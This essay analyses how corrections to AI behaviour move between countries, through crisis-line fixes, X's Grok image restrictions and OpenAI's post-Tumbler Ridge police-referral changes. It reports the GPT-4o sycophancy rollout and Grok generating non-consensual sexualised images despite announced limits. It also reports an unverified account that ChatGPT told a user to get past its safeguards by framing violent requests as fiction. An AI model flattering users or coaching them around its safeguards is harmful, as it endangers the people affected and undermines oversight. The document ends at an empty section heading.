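# How corrections to AI behaviour move between countries and institutions with different rules

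## What a behaviour fix contains and what changes when it moves

A behaviour fix is a change that stops an AI system, or a platform that relies on one, from doing something people have judged wrong. For example, a company might alter a chatbot's model or the product around it because the chatbot flatters its users or answers questions it should decline. People often discover the fault in one place while the same system is in use in many others, and someone then has to decide whether to apply the fix there too. Each of those places is a deployment, a setting with its own users, data, law and responsible body. A deployment can be a whole country, a single hospital, or the version of a product for speakers of one language.

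No research field has formed around this question. The available evidence comes from product failures, training experiments, content moderation and European law. Separating a fix into its parts makes this evidence easier to interpret.

### A crisis line, moved abroad

Suppose a company runs a chatbot in the United States, and its staff notice that it often offers only sympathy when users mention suicide. The company changes the chatbot so that any mention of suicide brings up 988, the American crisis line. The finding is what the staff observed. The judgement is the company's view that such replies are unacceptable, together with the threshold it chose for stepping in, which is any mention of suicide. The implementation is the technical change that displays 988.

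Now the company's Polish office asks whether it should adopt the fix. The finding probably holds in Poland, since both countries use the same model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. But the finding isn't certain to hold, because the American staff were reading conversations in English.

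The phone number in the fix has to change from country to country. The crisis line 988 works in the US and Canada. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, uses a directory of services in more than 170 countries to point British users to the Samaritans and Japanese users to Life Link. When Polish researchers tested 29 chatbots on conversations about suicide, they rated 14 inadequate, 15 marginal and none adequate, as Scienceline reported. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 at first gave the wrong number. Most of the chatbots offered American numbers, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, and just over half found the right one even after the researchers gave a location.

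The last part, the threshold, is the hard one. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others (both rates are made up for illustration). Out of a million messages, 500 contain these signs and the detector catches 450. It also flags about 9,995 messages that don't contain them, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. A higher threshold would produce fewer false flags but miss more of the 500. How many needless warnings to accept in order to reach one more person is a value judgment, and a Polish clinician may make it differently from an American one.

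Clinicians disagree about which replies are desirable. OpenAI drew on a network of doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and when experts rated the chatbot's replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI does not break the figure down by country, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from differences between countries and how much might arise between any two psychiatrists.

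Users also disagree about how an AI should reply to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. The survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people to rank six possible replies. Acknowledging the person and then showing crisis resources ranked highest. Respondents were split on connecting the person to a human at once, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The fix's central feature is offering resources or a handoff instead of further conversation. On a scale where positive numbers favour that approach, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, while people with two or more markers of risk, whom the fix is meant to help, were close to indifferent, averaging +0.07.

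There is a technical problem as well as an ethical one. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covered eleven studies and concluded that chatbots match expert judgement at the extremes of risk but fail to distinguish between the intermediate levels. Most arguments about a threshold concern those intermediate levels.

Thresholds also change after a country or institution has accepted them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that lets ChatGPT weigh warning signs from earlier, separate conversations, using short notes kept for a limited time. Clinicians advised on when the system should write a note and how long it should take the note into account. A country that accepted a crisis banner might well have concerns about stored records of its citizens in distress.

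### Where a fix can sit

How much choice a deployment allows depends a good deal on where the company has put the fix. The deepest place is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds. Companies change weights in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

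A fix in the weights goes wherever the model goes. To confine it to Poland, the company would have to maintain, test and serve a second copy of the model. Undoing the fix is also clumsy, because companies bundle many changes into one update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case involving GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company restored the previous version of the whole model, which took about 24 hours and also removed the changes it wanted to keep.

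Late the night before, on the Sunday, OpenAI had made a quicker fix by editing the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A company can write a different one for each product or country and can delete a line in minutes, so it is a natural place for local rules.

Even a short instruction can affect an AI model's performance. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface were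 unaffected because they never had the instruction.

Filters sit outside the model. A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks them or triggers another action. Anthropic uses one to decide when to show its crisis banner. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Google lets business customers set their own blocking level for four kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment, but offers no such setting for its child sexual abuse material filter. This combines a global floor, rules that apply in every deployment and that no locality may change, with a local layer on top. Providers can also geoblock a function, which means switching it off for users who appear to be in a particular country.

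Finally, a fix may be a procedure for staff. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts. A manager can restrict a procedure to one country, or end it, by changing the instructions, but actions the team has already taken against a user are harder to reverse.

Real fixes are usually in several of these places at once. Anthropic handles conversations about suicide with reinforcement learning, a system prompt and a classifier. In tests without the system prompt, meant to show the model's underlying tendencies, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. These figures are useful for understanding what all deployments share, but they are a poor guide to what a user in Warsaw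 sees, because that also depends on the local layer.

### What differs between deployments

Some differences between places affect the finding. People express despair differently in different languages, and a classifier trained on American conversations may miss a Polish idiom or rate one as more serious than it is. Data also differ for more ordinary reasons, such as one hospital having older patients than another or using a different make of scanner. These differences matter a great deal in federated learning, where several sites train a shared model without pooling their records.

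The judgement also depends on the standing of families, clergy and doctors when someone is in distress, which varies from place to place. The authorities' response varies too. A fix that involves alerting the emergency services can be helpful where an ambulance comes, but the same wording can be dangerous where attempted suicide is a crime and the police come.

Law is the easiest difference to document. Schwab and colleagues read the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They left out the US and China to focus on places that have to govern models built elsewhere. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the four topics they looked for: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. The jurisdictions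 therefore broadly agree on which topics to cover, but only 22% of the 382 provisions are binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Jurisdictions also differ in the details of their rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's stricter duties, unless its provider can rebut the presumption, but does not meet South Korea's threshold. Rules on the danger that people lose control of an AI system have different requirements and different triggers in each of four places. The United Arab Emirates bans AI systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans, New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a kill switch, India calls for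 human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice includes a duty not to proceed.

The rules on incident reports matter most for how fixes move. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours for a report, and a Brazilian resolution for the courts allows 72. Under Korea's guidance, financial firms should report immediately but face no penalty if they don't. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. No instrument in the sample creates a body to combine reports of the same failure from several models or deployments. A finding made in one country therefore has no official route to another, though the company can choose to pass it on.

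These findings are about texts, which may not show how firms respond to them in practice. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed explained that Japanese firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal form. The mapping also concerns severe risks from general-purpose models, so it is only indirect evidence of how twenty governments would regard a crisis banner.

### Everywhere at once, or place by place

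The first argument for applying a fix everywhere is that it protects people who would otherwise go without it. If a fault is in the shared model, users elsewhere remain exposed to a problem the company already knows about for as long as local deliberation lasts. Protection also becomes unequal, and the inequality tends to follow the company's commercial priorities. By August 2025 OpenAI had begun to localise its crisis resources in the US and Europe and planned to reach other markets later. Users elsewhere did get a link to an international directory, but they had the second-best version for reasons unrelated to their needs. The argument is strongest where the harm is grave and nobody defends the behaviour. Schwab and colleagues give the example of a model whose training and safety tuning determine whether it can produce sexual images of children, which may then appear anywhere. It is hard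 to see what a national consultation would add in such a case.

Its weakness is that it assumes a fix will still work after it moves. For example, an American phone number shown to a user in Poland looks like protection but doesn't provide any.

The argument for deciding locally is about who gets to choose the threshold. Whoever acts first sets it, and if the fix goes into the weights, everyone else receives that threshold with nothing to identify it. Anthropic openly says that what counts as an "appropriate" answer in training depends on feedback from people and on material reflecting the company's own idea of Claude's character. After the flattery episode, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference."

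Governments can also set defaults for others, though how often they will is disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the EU's code of practice will become a worldwide baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate model for each market would cost too much. They also cite Christoph (2026), who argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, except perhaps at the frontier, where rules may eventually require changes to the model. If Iradukunda is right, it matters which countries help write the rules. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, and none of them was African.

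The case for deciding locally also has a weakness. The body that claims to decide for a country's users may not act in their interests, and a government can refuse a protection precisely because it protects people from the government. Much therefore depends on which part of the fix is in dispute. A dispute over the finding needs a local test, and one over the phone number needs a directory. A deployment has a strong reason to depart from the fix only when the dispute is over the threshold or what the authorities will do with an alert, and even then it can use the finding.

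The operator of a deployment that receives a fix has four choices. It can adopt the fix unchanged, as Canada could with the crisis line, since 988 works there. It can adapt it, as Britain might by substituting the Samaritans and perhaps raising the threshold. It can wait while it tests the fix in its own users' language, in which case any harm from the delay falls on those users and somebody should set an end date. Or it can refuse, which requires a local veto, meaning the power to turn down, delay or reverse a fix made elsewhere. A provider can easily grant that power over a system prompt or an adjustable filter. If the fix changes the weights of a model the provider hosts, an operator that refuses must persuade the provider to keep an older version running, or find another model.

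## Grok's image editing and the choice between blocking by country and blocking everywhere

On a single day in January 2026, the social network X announced two restrictions in response to the scandal over Grok's image editing. They covered nearly the same behaviour, but X applied one to all users worldwide and the other only in countries where the images were illegal. Journalists, regulators and a court then examined how well the restrictions worked.

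### How the images spread

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. People could use it through a public account on X that replied to posts, a Grok feature built into X, an "Edit image" button on X, and a separate app and website.

Around 29 December 2025 the company began letting X users edit photos that other people had posted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Users could ask Grok's account to put a stranger in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized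 Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised vary with the method. The Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Its conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, included men and children and estimated 65%, or about three million, from a random sample of 20,000. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

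The most widely repeated figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is scaled up from 101 images in the Center's sample to all the images Grok had posted. With a count that small, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The larger totals, including the figure of three million, depend more on what the Center counted as sexual than on chance. It included swimwear, and no model can tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed, so three million can't be read as the number of crimes. It is still far larger than the 43,000 sexual videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023.

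### X's two fixes

The company's early measures were narrow. It said it added a filter around 4 January to reject requests for sexualised content involving minors. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying users. TechSpot pointed out that this only stopped free users from making requests in public replies. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the app, and the company had not changed the standalone Grok app.

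Meanwhile, governments acted independently. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Both bans were temporary. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). California announced an investigation on 14 January.

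Late that day X published its statement. The first measure, which I will call the editing rule, stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

One measure covered every user everywhere, including paying subscribers. The other was a geoblock that stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing through the Grok account and the Grok feature inside X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

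Users can make a picture of a recognisable person in clothes they never wore either by editing a photograph or by generating a new image, for example from a name or a description. News reports soon treated the separate measures on editing and generating as one. The Associated Press story by Kurtenbach (2026), *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, opened by describing the limit on editing as applying only where the law required it.

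X chose the threshold for the editing rule, which applies worldwide as a minimum. The rule is stricter than one based on consent, because it also stops people from editing pictures of themselves, as Musk had done for a joke. The geoblock's threshold depends on each country's law, so somebody at X has the difficult job of deciding what each law forbids and keeping the list up to date. TechSpot named the UK as one place where the geoblock applied. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence there, but Ofcom noted that creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February. A geoblock that exactly followed the law on creation would have started about three weeks late. It is also unclear whether a bikini picture counts as intimate under every such law.

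### Where the restrictions held

The restrictions worked best on Grok's public account. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that by early February the account was no longer producing as many sexualised images. Conger and colleagues found that it mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

The results were much worse elsewhere. On 15 January the Associated Press confirmed that free users could still edit images using the button on X or the separate app and website. The tool also generated people in bikinis for a free account based in California. A day later the Guardian reported that it had made short videos of real women stripped to bikinis and posted them on X, with no sign of moderation.

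Some of this is consistent with X's statement. The button and the separate app were not "the Grok account", and the geoblock let Californians generate bikini pictures if X thought this was legal there. Every line of the statement could be accurate and the whole could still mislead readers about how much had changed.

In a more pointed test by Reuters, nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves and told Grok that the people shown had not consented or were especially vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The reporters were looking for failures, so this 82% rate does not show how often an ordinary user would get such images. But the restriction is meant to prevent sexualised images made without consent, and Grok often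 produced them even when told there was none. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) appeared on 3 February, almost three weeks after X's statement.

Neither of X's measures dealt with the images that already existed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct URL. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

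Most of the documented gaps were between products rather than between countries. A worldwide rule protects fewer people than its scope suggests if it covers only one of four ways to reach the tool.

### The investigations so far

A Dutch court moved faster than the regulators. Offlimits, an Amsterdam organisation that works against online sexual abuse, filed for an urgent order on 19 February. On 6 March the companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok could produce non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material. Three days later, on the day the two sides met, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photo of a real person into a sexualised video. The companies admitted in court that they had not tested prompts that mentioned underage ages, because such prompts are prohibited. PPC Land reported that the judge found this hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok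 could not produce such material.

On 26 March the court banned Grok from undressing people in images without their explicit consent if they live in the Netherlands, and banned child sexual abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok for as long as the violations continued. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. These were summary proceedings, so the ruling is not a final decision on liability.

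Britain's Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography. A chatbot that makes an image for one person in private may fall outside all three, which leaves much the same gap as X's fix did. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. In its investigation of X, Ofcom was by October deciding whether the company had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had by then changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s and users of unverified age, and Ofcom narrowed its inquiry to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

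The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December. That day, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called the investigation a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. Large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week that Vergnolle's article appeared.

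In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), Virginia argues that X's January statements were false or misleading, partly because users could still make the images on the standalone app and website. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

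### Whose location should count

The day after X's announcement, Rachel Morrogh of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre objected that people in unprotected countries could still alter images of people in protected ones. Law Society Gazette's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026) also reports her more familiar complaint that users can get round a geoblock with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

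Some people can use VPNs to get around a geoblock, but one that stops most people may still be worth having. The other objection would apply even if geoblocking worked perfectly. Suppose a man in a country with no relevant law makes a bikini picture of a woman in Dublin and posts it on X. The geoblock doesn't stop him because it checks his location, and Irish law has done nothing to stop him making the picture. The harm to her still occurs in Dublin, where her colleagues can see it.

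The objection to a worldwide rule is that it imposes one country's law on people who had no say in it. This objection looks weak when the rule is against undressing strangers in images, because it is hard to think of a legitimate interest that a country would lose if Grok stopped doing this everywhere. Otto Volgenant, a lawyer for Offlimits, said that nowhere in the world may anyone undress people without their explicit consent, physically or online, though he was speaking as an advocate and X's geoblock is based on the assumption that the law does differ between countries. The objection is stronger when other governments could use the same power. Countries disagree about what clothing is revealing, and a government that can set a worldwide rule against indecent pictures could also set one against unflattering cartoons of its president.

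The Amsterdam court took a position between these by basing its order on where the victim lives. PPC Land and Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explain that EU data protection law allows people to sue in the country where they habitually reside, and that the court treated the use of a real person's face as processing of that person's data. The order protects a woman in Utrecht from a user in Texas, but pictures of Texas residents remain subject to Texas law.

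Grok does not check where the people in a photo live, so Offlimits (2026) concluded that the companies may no longer offer the function anywhere. If that is right, a rule made for Dutch residents has effects worldwide. But this is the winning side's reading, and the court did not order a worldwide ban. It declined to make X's American company stop spreading images of fictional persons outside the Netherlands because it had no jurisdiction. A fictional person has no residence that would connect the case to a Dutch court. The companies could try to comply by checking where everyone in a photo lives, but they would have to gather more data about strangers to protect their privacy, so refusing to undress any real person seems simpler.

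### Three rulings on worldwide removal

Courts had already dealt with the dispute over whether to block by country or everywhere, but for material that was already online. The geoblocks in those cases depended on the viewer's location, whereas X's depended on the location of the person making the image.

In September 2019, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Google v CNIL* on the right to have a search engine drop certain links from the results for one's name. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had told Google to drop such links from every version of its site. Google dropped them only from its European versions and offered to block them for anyone searching from the country of the person concerned. The CNIL fined it €100,000. The court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google did have to remove the links from the versions for all member states and, where necessary,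 take measures to prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them by searching for the name.

The judges accepted the victim's argument that a link seen abroad can do immediate and substantial harm to someone in the EU. They agreed that this would justify an EU law requiring worldwide removal, but found that the EU had not passed one. Many countries have no right to have links removed, or weigh privacy against the public's access to information differently, and EU lawmakers had struck that balance only for the EU. The court added that EU law did not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority could still order it after weighing the rights involved.

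Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*. A Facebook user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, with a comment calling her a "corrupt oaf" and a traitor. Austrian courts found the comment defamatory, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. The EU court held that the e-commerce directive did not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove the comment and identical copies worldwide. An order could also cover posts with equivalent wording, as long as Facebook did not have to make a fresh judgement about each one.

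The judges reasoned briefly that the directive set no geographical limit on such orders, so national courts could make them as long as they respected international law. They did not explain what international law allows. This leaves the objection about imposing one country's law on others largely unanswered. The objection was rather strong in this case, because many countries would treat harsh words about a politician as ordinary political speech.

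The Australian case, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), began with the stabbing of a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. The Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove 65 posts of the attack. X blocked them only in Australia, and the Commissioner went to court because Australians with a VPN could still see them. In May 2024 Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order that required X to hide the posts from everyone.

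Kennett agreed that the geoblock was incomplete. Under the Australian statute, material counts as removed only when no user in Australia can reach it, even with a VPN. But the statute requires only "all reasonable steps". If those steps included worldwide deletion, an Australian official would decide what people in every other country could see. Kennett did not think Parliament had meant that, and also doubted that an American court would enforce an order to delete material worldwide.

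Together, the rulings give the victim's objection less weight than Morrogh would want, but the Australian case is a poor match for Grok. The Commissioner was worried about what people in Australia might watch, and a geoblock on Australian viewers deals with most of that. X's barrister told the court that the bishop wanted the video to stay online. A sexualised deepfake harms the person shown, whoever is watching. *Google v CNIL* is closer, because the harm there also fell on a particular person. But the links in that case led to information that people elsewhere might have good reason to find, which is hard to say of a fake picture of a stranger undressed.

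### What followed

Later decisions have not settled on one rule. In October 2019 the Delhi High Court, in a defamation case brought by the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev, ordered platforms to remove content uploaded from India worldwide and to block content uploaded from abroad only in India. In March 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled Google's fine because French law had not given the CNIL the power to order worldwide removal. The Australian Commissioner dropped the Federal Court case in June 2024. EU lawmakers have allowed an authority in one member state to order the removal of terrorist content throughout the Union.

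The Delhi court's approach would do little for the woman in Dublin. If the maker of the picture is abroad, the image is blocked only in Ireland, and her relatives, friends or employers in other countries can still see it. The Amsterdam court's approach protects her better because it is based on where she lives, but it relies on companies that can't tell from a photo whether the person in it is covered.

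These limits apply to courts and regulators. X can still set a worldwide rule of its own, as it did for editing, because no state is then giving orders to people in another. X could have done the same for generated images, and on every Grok product. That would have applied one view of what counts as revealing clothing in every country, but X had already accepted this when it wrote the editing rule.

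## When ChatGPT conversations are reported to police: the changes after Tumbler Ridge

After a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, OpenAI faced questions about how its employees decide whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. These questions concerned a staff procedure, whereas X's restrictions on Grok limited what the tool would produce. OpenAI told Canada's government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users. But it also reports users in other countries, where a mistaken report may lead to anything from a brief police visit to a long detention.

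### The banned account and the shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. After human reviewers looked at the account, the company banned it but did not contact the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a referral to police (O'Leary, 2026).

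In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante describes an internal debate in which some employees argued that the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. Everyone was discussing the same conversations, so they must have disagreed about what the messages meant or how much danger would justify alerting police.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). When her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It then gave the police that account's details.

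### What OpenAI promised Canada

Four Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary wrote to one of them, AI minister Evan Solomon, with a list of commitments. Some are for Canada and others change ChatGPT as a whole, but the letter does not separate the two.

Under the new referral criteria, OpenAI's staff can refer a user to police if they see a potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

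O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun this work with experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting. Someone the company had already banned might well meet the new test after falling just short of the old one, and might still be dangerous, but she does not mention anyone reviewing earlier cases.

OpenAI promised to keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government and Canadian experts, taking account of "the Canadian context". O'Leary does not say whether the revised criteria would apply only to users in Canada.

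The direct points of contact, which the ministers asked for, are specific to Canada. They are meant to get information quickly to the right Canadian police force once OpenAI has decided to refer someone.

OpenAI's commitments on local helplines and repeat violators are both general. The helpline commitment continues the localising of crisis resources that OpenAI had already begun. To catch repeat violators, OpenAI said it would get better at spotting banned people who open new accounts and would periodically review the thresholds in its automated detection systems. This needs little local debate, since a banned user can open a second account from anywhere.

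O'Leary was writing to one government and understandably did not mention the police in other countries. The omission matters for the general criteria because a reader in Kenya or Turkey could not learn from the letter which police force OpenAI would contact about a local user, whether the same test applied there, or whether anyone in the country could ask for a different one. Even in Canada the plans were slow to appear. Giansante wrote in late May that OpenAI had yet to explain how it would meet its commitments.

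### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the procedure in more detail. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers dismiss most low-risk cases or enforce the company's rules, and pass a small number on for deeper investigation using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This test of risk is much broader than the June 2025 test, which was about planning.

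The post names no country. Under it, users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but it does not mention telling users about a police referral or letting them contest one. An appeal might come too late to help anyway, because OpenAI can't remove a name from police records the way it can restore an account.

OpenAI gave the first figure on 30 October in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, saying it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria raised the number.

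OpenAI is more open about requests from governments. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also reported that it received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. These periods don't match that of the referral figure, but the difference is large. OpenAI now contacts the authorities on its own initiative far more often than they contact it in an emergency.

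OpenAI supported its claim that referrals help to disrupt violent plots by linking to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to the report that Rijo summarises, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over what he typed without ChatGPT's replies.

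The lawyer's objection deserves some attention because a violent sentence can look quite different if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story. Police who see only half of a conversation are therefore more likely to make a mistake. If the man was released on 13 August after 54 days, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI's report about him was not one of the 200 or more that the company counted from July onwards.

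The October post also announced new limits on ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that ChatGPT would give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. It would also limit the practical information teenagers could get about weapons and security systems. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might temporarily suspend the account if this happened repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out that the company had not defined the warning signs that would make ChatGPT more cautious.

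OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised anonymised examples and relevant data but, as Rijo observed, has not committed to counting referrals by country.

### The disputes with British Columbia

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's central allegation, that OpenAI's review team recommended alerting the RCMP, Canada's national police, and the company's leaders refused. The province also alleges that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested these claims. In a short response, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

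The two sides also disagree about which courts should hear the cases. Victims and their families had already brought claims in California, and a week before the province announced its suit, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of them. It argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, defended suing in California, arguing that OpenAI had decided there not to report the account. As with Grok, the harm occurred outside the country where the company acted.

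British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. The Canadian Press reported on 30 October that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner is mainly interested in how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, and whether such replies could influence behaviour.

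The public has therefore heard about the conversations mostly through unverified reports. In September, the American magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. The Canadian Press noted in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) that the magazine did not describe its sources. Sharma asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covered another media report alleging that the chatbot had also advised the shooter on 3D-printed weapon accessories.

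Without the missing records, it is hard to say which fix was needed. If the messages of June 2025 fell short of the old test, the test was arguably too strict. If they met it and managers overruled their reviewers, the test may have been fine and the company needed a better way to make decisions. If ChatGPT gave the kind of help alleged in press reports, the most urgent fault was in the model's replies. OpenAI has loosened the test for everyone, and people in other countries can't check whether that was the right fix.

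### How many false referrals a looser test produces

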